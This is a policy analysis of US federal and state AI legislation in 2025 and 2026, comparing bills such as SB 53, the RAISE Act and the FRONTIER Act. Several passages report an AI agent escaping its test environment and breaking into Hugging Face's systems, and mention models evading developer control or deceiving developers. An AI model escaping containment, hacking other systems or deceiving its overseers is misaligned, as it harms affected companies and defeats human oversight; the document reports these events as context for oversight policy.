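Most earlier AI laws dealt with research or the government's own use of AI. At least 15 bills from a cross-party group of senators have become law since 2019, according to the Senate AI Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*. One launched a national AI research programme, and another set rules for federal agencies that use AI.

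Congress passed both as parts of much larger bills. The research programme was in the defence bill that became law over Trump's veto in 2021, which shows that an AI clause can survive a veto if it is in a bill that members badly want to pass. Trump's objections had nothing to do with AI research, so the vote doesn't show that two-thirds of Congress would defy a president over AI.

### The vote to keep state AI laws

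In June 2025, the Senate considered a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported this moratorium, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

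The opponents were also well organised. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists among them legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports that more than 260 state lawmakers signed one letter. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell worked with Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* describes their discussion with the attorneys general of their states. Cantwell complained that a revised draft made $42 billion in broadband funding depend on states giving up enforcement.

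Republicans who opposed the moratorium mostly talked about children and the role of the states. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Blackburn saw states as the ones protecting children and content creators. After the vote, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas said states could now "protect our kids from the harms of completely unregulated AI", according to The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). A Republican could make these arguments against a clause in the president's bill without supporting any federal regulation.

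A failed compromise suggests that opponents of the ban wanted more than a promise about children. Two days before the vote, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years. States could keep laws on subjects such as children's online safety and artists' voices, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have used that test to challenge the laws the deal was supposed to protect. Cantwell said the deal "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" and called it a giveaway to technology companies, as IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports.

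Blackburn dropped the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole moratorium. Cruz then voted to remove it too, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the larger bill, voted to keep it. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes that Cruz blamed the defeat on China, California's Democratic governor and left-wing groups, without mentioning the Republican governors and legislators who had opposed the moratorium.

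Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the 99–1 vote suggests, since some of its supporters changed sides once it was going to lose. The largest technology companies and the White House's advisers still lost a vote in a Republican Senate. Sceptics who stress organised interests can explain this defeat, because governors and attorneys general are organised interests too. They had their own powers to defend, and protecting children gave them a reason they could state in public.

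Trump still signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. In a statement printed by ALXnow, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, accused him of using the order to get around opposition in both chambers.

### Agreeing about children and disagreeing about frontier AI

In 2026, Cruz and the Democratic senator Brian Schatz sponsored the CHATBOT Act, a bill to protect children from chatbots. But when Schatz co-sponsored a frontier AI safety bill that September, Cruz blocked it. Their agreement about protecting children did not extend to how much power the government should have over developers.

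Work on child safety may even have delayed work on frontier AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. Committees have limited time for AI, which is a risk for advocates who hope to start with child safety and move on to testing.

### Security arguments: chips, tests and kill switches

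The security argument did best when senators used it to restrict sales to China. The GAIN AI Act, by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. The bill also had an economic argument, since American companies were short of chips. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it and negotiators left it out of the final version.

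The 77–20 vote is weak evidence of support for the chip clause, because it was on the whole defence bill and few senators would reject a military budget over one clause. The clause's removal also shows that AI measures in must-pass bills are vulnerable, because a few negotiators can take them out without another vote.

The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill did not get a floor vote in its first year. In September 2026 its sponsors wrote to congressional leaders asking for one. Their argument was more concrete than at the launch because they could now point to an actual incident. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked public websites and removed doubts about the danger to computer systems (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

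Members most often cited an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 July, House members unveiled a bill to let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown.

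A month after the breach, the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan proposed another bill, this one to monitor how well AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, cites the breach as a reason. Harrigan's support shows that a Republican will back a bill about superintelligence, at least when it proposes monitoring and comes soon after an incident.

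In September, the Republican senator John Kennedy also proposed a kill switch, but one that companies would control. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he thought nothing else was achievable before the election. Lieu, Moran and Kennedy used "kill switch" to describe very different laws. A developer that ignored a dangerous model would face a government order under the House bill, but under Kennedy's it could decide for itself what to do.

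Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have used almost every argument available. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers "clear rules of the road" and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic supporter, told the Pro-Human AI Assembly that the bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than in "the national security apparatus". This more democratic argument for openness conflicts with the security argument for testing in secret.

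These arguments won sponsors from both parties but not enough support for a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. On 15 September, Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's bill or Bernie Sanders's planned ban on superintelligence (*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

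### Job losses and electricity bills

Concern about job losses has produced bipartisan bills, mostly to collect information. In November 2025 Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs and other job changes caused by AI. A senator who doesn't expect mass unemployment could still vote for the bill, because the reports would show whether it was happening.

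Warner put safety first when he had a chance to propose a law on the Senate floor the following September, although he already had a jobs bill. He said that if Congress got safety wrong, it might miss its chance to deal with the workforce, liability and national security. Voters may find job loss the most compelling subject, as Trippenbach and colleagues' message test suggests.

The economic complaint closest to winning a vote that month was about electricity, and the measure addressing it would not have made any AI model safer. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that this "relatively toothless" measure, on the costs that AI adds to consumers' bills, was the only one on AI that Congress could plausibly pass before the election.

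### The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks

The best chance for a frontier AI law in 2026 was a bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating. Thune decides which bills reach the Senate floor, and Cruz chairs the committee that would handle this one. They could build on an AI bill by Thune and Klobuchar that the same committee had approved in the previous Congress.

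In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warning had jolted lawmakers. The talks had begun before the warning, but sources now said the senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The sources saw it as the only bill with a chance before 2027.

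Coxon was worried about the end of humanity, but Cruz described a narrower danger. He said the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Governments already try to control biological and nuclear weapons, so this focus probably made the subject easier for Republicans to accept. It also left open whether the law would cover the kind of failure that had caused the alarm, in which AI systems escaped their tests and hacked other computers.

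Details of the draft came out over the next few days. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let companies challenge that decision in federal court. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The senators had not settled any of these powers, which were strong for a bill whose Republican authors had usually favoured light regulation.

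Thune defended the bill by saying guardrails on the most serious threats would not harm America's "ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Opponents cited the same race as a reason not to regulate. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge to China". Thune had not proposed a moratorium, so Johnson was answering a much more drastic idea than the one Republican senators were discussing.

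Trump went further. He wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. In the same post he called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history. He also said existing powers over AI companies were enough, which suggested he would not sign a new law.

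Not all Republican senators followed him. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted industry to write the first rules. Thune kept negotiating but questioned whether the bill would get "any traction". John Barrasso, who counts votes for the Republicans, did not expect a vote on the bill. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's weekly policy lunch had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

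### The dispute over state laws

The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as models helping people design biological weapons. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She wanted national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected that disagreements over how far to go would make the negotiations difficult.

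On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other groups, ranging from the Institute for Family Studies to Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders about the dangers of AI, which they called "catastrophic and plausibly existential" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They did not use the word "extinction", and they gave national security and the future of American communities as reasons to act.

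Almost the whole Senate united behind state laws in 2025, when the moratorium would have overridden them without offering federal rules in return. In 2026, negotiators were proposing to override state laws in exchange for federal duties on developers, and senators could reasonably disagree about whether those duties were strong enough to justify the trade. The trade also appeals to developers, which would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks.

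### The stall and the blocked bill

The House planned to meet for only one more week before the election, and the Senate for three. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). By 29 September, the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not act until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

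Warner also asked that day for unanimous consent to pass his own bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

Schatz argued that companies preparing huge share sales could not be trusted to put safety ahead of profit. Cruz's objection was enough to stop the bill. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the board would have too much power. He preferred a role for "independent judges", wanted the law to deal with differing state rules, and again mentioned the race with China.

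A single objection blocks unanimous consent, so nobody knows how many Republicans would have voted for the bill. Warner and Cruz were closer than the result suggests, since both were working on mandatory duties for frontier developers and would have given the Commerce Department a large role. They differed mainly over who could stop a release and what would happen to state laws, and better wording about catastrophe could not have resolved either disagreement.

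While the Senate was rejecting Warner's request, Trump was having lunch with technology executives. They signed a statement that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and said it might make sense to turn some of the steps into law later. When asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said they were "outstanding people". The statement gave Republicans a reason to wait that didn't require them to deny that AI was dangerous.

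### What candidates and campaign groups talked about

In the midterm campaign, candidates talked mostly about more familiar harms than the weapons and rogue systems that Congress had been discussing in September. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) found candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These are close to the subjects that Trippenbach and colleagues found most compelling.

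The main campaign groups also chose broad language. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, led Public First, which supports AI safeguards. One of them, the Democrat Brad Carson, said the issue "transcends party labels", according to Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'*. The rival group Leading the Future, which planned to spend $100 million, spoke of "innovation policy". Neither phrase mentioned a danger, so a candidate could accept either group's help without taking a position on extinction or on any particular bill.

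Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The groups' results are weak evidence of how well their messages worked, because the groups chose which candidates to support and Democrats won almost every close race. The campaign themes still matter for what Congress does next, because new members who promised to protect jobs and lower electricity bills have not promised their voters a law requiring AI testing.

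### The caucus formed after the election

On 19 November, Whitesides, Beyer and Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that seven Republicans were among its 26 founding members, despite the White House's opposition to regulation. The founders promised to bring in outside experts and push for bills from both parties. They warned about loss of control and national security while promising not to hold back innovation.

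Seven Republicans are less than a quarter of the 31 that Democrats would need in the new House to override a veto, and joining a caucus doesn't commit a member to vote for any bill. The caucus could still matter if its members persuade colleagues, and Fong's research on committees suggests that some can.

Other members want to change how Congress handles AI. Newsweek reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, has proposed a joint House and Senate committee, modelled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. Lieu wants a special House committee with members from both parties. A permanent committee would give some legislators a reason to keep working on AI when it is out of the news, which would help prevent the kind of neglect that weakened pandemic preparedness.

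Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, expects none of this to work, because AI companies fund campaigns and help write the rules. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. The moratorium vote is the best evidence against him, although senators only had to deny the companies something they wanted rather than regulate them.

### What explains each change

Incidents best explain the new sponsors in the summer of 2026. The kill switch bill and the monitoring bill appeared within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, and their supporters cited it. The FRONTIER Act is a partial exception. It appeared on the same day as the kill switch bill, but its sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), which Roll Call had covered as a draft in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year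 preemption of state laws*, 2026). The breach may have affected when the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, but not most of its contents.

The September talks are harder to explain by incidents alone. The breach happened in July, but the talks gained urgency only after Coxon resigned. A resignation from inside a leading company may have made the danger more believable, or may just have given reporters a person to write about. It sped up negotiations that had already begun but did not settle the arguments about states and courts.

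Arguments can't easily explain the timing, since politicians had been talking about China and bioweapons for years. They do help explain what the senators proposed once they felt pressure to act. Cruz responded to alarm about systems escaping human control with a bill about biological and nuclear threats, which fitted views Republicans already held.

Solender points out that Congress has tended to cooperate after crises, and that it passed big laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But President Biden wanted to sign all three. During the 2026 crisis, the president called the danger a hoax. His opposition, the calendar or the unresolved clauses alone could have stopped a bill.

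The timing of the November caucus fits the election better than the incidents. The founders announced it 16 days after the vote and four months after the breach, citing polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue and 43 per cent trusted neither party to manage it. But Moran and Whitesides had already taken up the cause. Moran had co-sponsored the kill switch bill in July, and Whitesides had proposed his monitoring bill before the campaign's final weeks. The election gave them a chance to recruit colleagues.

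## What each argument leaves in or out of AI laws

California and New York have gone further than Congress by enacting laws on frontier AI. In both states, the legislature first passed a stricter text than the one the governor later signed or negotiated. Comparing the versions shows which clauses were removed.

Seven questions cover most of the substance of a frontier AI law:

- Which developers does it cover?
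- Which harms does it name?
- Must developers write a safety plan and follow it?
- Must anyone outside the company test the model or check the plan?
- Can anyone stop a release?
- What do developers pay if they break the law or cause harm?
- Does it override the laws of states or cities?

A law can name the most severe harms and still require very little. If developers only have to publish a document, it makes little practical difference whether the document mentions extinction. Yet advocates tend to watch the list of harms most closely.

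The table answers most of these questions for California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and for two versions of New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act).

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Training above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Much as SB 53 |
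| Size of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Much as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Write and follow it, and take reasonable care | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | None required | None required |
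| Limit on release | No release at "unreasonable risk" | None | No release at "unreasonable risk" | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### California: from a duty of care to a duty to publish

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both California bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Its supporters warned that AI could soon help people make biological weapons or attack the power grid. They also said the leading companies had already promised to test for such dangers, so the bill would mostly require them to keep that promise.

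Opponents answered with economic arguments. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Other critics feared that developers would stop publishing model weights because a court might hold them responsible for what strangers did with a copy.

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection probably didn't decide the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties. The enacted text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), states that smaller companies'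 models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Newsom may have minded the narrow coverage less in SB 53 because its duties were lighter.

Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to a bill that Newsom had vetoed "amidst industry opposition", and the duties in SB 53 are much lighter. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. But the law sets no standard for the plan, so a company with a weak plan complies as long as it follows that plan. The earlier bill's duty of care remains only in the preamble, which states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and nobody can sue a company for ignoring the preamble.

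The kinds of harm covered barely changed between the two bills. Both name weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by AI systems acting on their own, and SB 53 explicitly adds a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Advocates who cared about loss of control therefore got it included in SB 53, but without most of the duties previously attached to it.

Legislators also scaled back SB 53 before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced the attorney general's power to update who is covered with yearly recommendations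 from a state department.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.01 per cent for one with $10 billion in revenue. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $200 million on computation could have faced a $20 million fine, but only if its violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

A less visible cut limits which incidents developers must report. Under SB 53, they must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach, for example, caused no reported injuries, so a developer in that position could argue that California's law did not require a report. Developers must also report a model that deceives them, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

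Supporters of SB 53 cited transparency and public trust as well as the risk of catastrophe, and the law's preamble starts with California's lead in AI innovation. Unions, civil society groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic backed it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and three other business groups wanted further amendments.

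State senators approved SB 53 by 37 votes to none when it contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Assembly later added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The Senate then passed the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill lost unanimous support once it placed substantial duties on developers, which fits the pattern in Congress.

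### New York: a strict bill rewritten to match a weaker law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by large majorities that included Republicans. The bill's Democratic sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, argued for it much as Wiener had for SB 1047, warning of weapons and of crimes committed by AI systems without human control. Industry groups again objected that the bill would burden innovation and add to a patchwork of state rules.

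Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed New York's RAISE Act in December on condition that legislators replace much of the text with language close to that of California's AI law. Legislators dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and cut the fines by 90%. Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the two states.

New York kept some stronger clauses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that developers there must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also keep the state informed about who owns them, and state officials can write detailed rules. These clauses help the state learn about problems but don't let it keep a dangerous model off the market.

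### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, the broad bill from which they later took the FRONTIER Act. The draft followed the California model, with two large additions: outside auditors and an override of state laws.

The auditors would be private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. Every six months, the auditor would check whether the developer was following its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. California's law does not include the second check. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the center, compared with its current $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*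 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

The draft's definition of catastrophic risk used California's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but did not require the harm to come from a single incident. A model that stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies could therefore count.

Under the draft, fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a violation that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this might still be more lenient than state law, which doesn't clearly cap what a developer can owe for one day. But the draft looks harsher than state law for a single violation that lasts many days.

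The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois by making similar duties national, but Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would have removed other state duties outright. For example, California requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and smaller developers and those that release open models would no longer have had to do so. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and injured people could still have sued under ordinary product liability law.

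The sponsors gave mostly economic and security reasons. Obernolte spoke of innovation and American leadership, and Trahan spoke of threats to national security, safety and the workforce. They also wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties". Trahan's office defended the three-year limit on the override as a way to make Congress return to the subject.

### Objections from left, right and safety groups

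Most objections were to the override of state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". The presidents of two unions, one for teachers and one for flight attendants, gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project both said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. California's law is a floor because other states can require more, as New York did. The draft would have barred them from doing so until its override expired. Haworth also said the draft would trade away laws on child safety and civil rights. That seems overstated, since the draft expressly preserved general laws and laws on the use of AI. But the Future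 of Privacy Forum warns that courts might struggle to classify a chatbot law that regulates how a company trains its model.

The Alliance for Secure AI had a more mixed reaction. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, welcomed the outside auditors and the attention to loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". An advocate applying that test would compare the new duties with the state duties they replace, clause by clause. The audits improved on every state law then in force, but the protection lost to preemption was harder to measure because it would have come mainly from laws that states had not yet written.

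NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits because they might expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen doubted that the government had the staff to enforce the law. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the challenge, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports.

These critics disagreed about who should make the rules, who should check compliance and how strict the rules should be. None of them objected to the draft's focus on catastrophe, so a different argument for the bill would not have resolved those disagreements.

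### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan changed the draft a lot in the seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The Act is stricter than the draft in some respects and looser in others.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | More duties above $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and most above $10 billion |
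| Catastrophic risk | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same, but from a single incident |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors for all large developers | Yearly compliance audits; licensed auditors only for the very largest |
| Stopping a release | Only through a court | The commerce secretary can suspend a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same, and $10 million a day for defying a suspension |
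| State laws | No state laws on model development for three years | No state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports |

The power to suspend a model is the most important addition. The commerce secretary could suspend one on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). That order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The developer could ask for a hearing and then go to court.

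The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also make this power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would face a new risk of suspension, but they would know what procedure the government had to follow.

Officials could raise the bill's computing and spending thresholds, but lowering them would take a new act of Congress. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, a model that now takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take 2 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the law.

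Enforcement would depend partly on who runs the Justice Department. State attorneys general could sue developers, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold. A federal administration that disliked the law could therefore delay a strong state case by filing a weak federal one. If a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it, the state could resume its own.

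Trahan's summary of the July bill lists no expiry date for the override, although Roll Call reported that it would expire after three years. An expiry date would give developers a reason to negotiate a permanent federal law rather than leave things as they are.

### Which remedies follow from which argument

The June draft also had a long section on jobs, which shows the kind of clause the jobs argument tends to produce. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes new questions in federal surveys, employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations, and prizes for accurate forecasters. If AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the employer would have to estimate what share of the job losses AI caused. The Labor Department would study how to help displaced workers. Nothing in the section would have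 stopped employers from replacing workers or paid those who lost their jobs.

The jobs section did not persuade the two union leaders, and the sponsors left it out of the FRONTIER Act. They could easily remove it because no safety clause relied on it.

The table extends the comparison to other arguments. It is partly inference, because most sponsors use several arguments at once and nobody has systematically compared the resulting bills.

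| Argument | Remedies it tends to produce | Risks it leaves largely untouched | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child safety | Removal of sexual images, age checks, limits on chatbots | Weapons, loss of control, stolen models, job loss | The Take It Down Act for images; otherwise inference |
| Jobs | Layoff notices, surveys, forecasts, retraining studies | Almost all catastrophic risks, and often job loss itself | Clauses in the June draft and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act; the gaps are inference |
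| Security | Government tests, protection of model weights, chip export controls, emergency shutdowns | Harm to children, bias, unemployment | Clauses in several bills whose sponsors also used other arguments; the gaps are inference |
| Extinction | Bans or pauses on superintelligence, international agreements | Most harms from models already on sale | Inference from a few proposals, none of them law |

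The rows mostly reflect which harm is named, not why people care about it. But someone who argued that job loss is an affront to workers' dignity might want the jobs clause to include a right to bargain over automation, which is very different from a survey. Security arguments come closest to covering what people who fear extinction want, since both call for testing models and giving someone the power to shut them down. Security officials may prefer to keep test results secret, though, and then the public couldn't judge whether the tests were any good.

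The argument behind a clause can still affect how it works. The FRONTIER Act would set an economic standard, with auditors asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Someone who thinks a company needs the public's consent for any risk above one in ten thousand would reject the model, because its risk is 100 times that limit.

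SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable risk" was more compatible with that moral view. Courts often weigh costs and benefits when they decide what is reasonable, but they could have decided that some risks are too great for a company to impose on strangers. The FRONTIER Act's test fits its sponsors' arguments about innovation, but it isn't clear that they chose it for that reason.

### A first step or a substitute?

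Supporters of weaker laws describe them as a start. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "not perfect" and "only the first step" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). SB 53's preamble likewise says more legislation may be needed.

Later bills seem to have built on SB 53. In May 2026, eight months after Newsom signed it, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which has a similar structure but restores the independent audits that California had dropped. The federal draft followed within weeks, and according to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the timing was probably not a coincidence. The federal draft added licences for the auditors, and the July bill added the power to suspend a model. Each set of drafters could copy definitions that another legislature had already debated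 and concentrate on what to add.

New York is the best evidence for the opposite reading. Its legislature had passed a stricter bill than California's, and California's milder law gave the governor a ready-made replacement. Virginia is a smaller example. An early version of a bill there would have set up licensed auditors, but the version that became law only orders a study of the idea.

Overrides make substitution more likely because they stop the process that produced the Illinois audits. SB 53 includes an override that bars California cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, but few were likely to try, and a federal override would matter far more.

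Whether a federal law would replace state laws can change whether advocates should accept a weak one, as a calculation with invented scores shows. Suppose a strict federal law is worth 100 points, a weak one 30, and no law nothing. If advocates refuse the weak law, they have a 20 per cent chance of getting the strict one, so refusing is worth 20 points on average. They should accept the weak law even if it ends all hope of the strict one. But suppose state laws are already worth 25 points and either federal law would replace them. Refusing is now worth 40 points on average: the 25 they already have, plus a 20 per cent chance of gaining 75 more. Accepting is worth 30 points, plus whatever chance remains of gaining another 70. The weak law is the better choice only if the chance of strengthening it later is more than about 14 per cent.

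The record so far supports the first-step reading for laws that leave other legislatures free to go further. There is little evidence about laws that don't, since Congress has not passed one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. California will soon provide a better test. The first official reports on safety incidents and on whether to update the law's coverage are due by January 2027, and legislators will have to decide whether to act on them.

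### Did the argument or the industry cause the cuts?

Industry opposition explains the cuts to state bills better than the choice of argument does. New York offers the clearest comparison because the sponsors had already made their case and won the vote before the governor changed the bill. The final law still covers the harms they warned about, but it omits the ban on risky releases and most of the fines. In California, the committee's analysis attributes the cuts in SB 53 to the bill's opponents.

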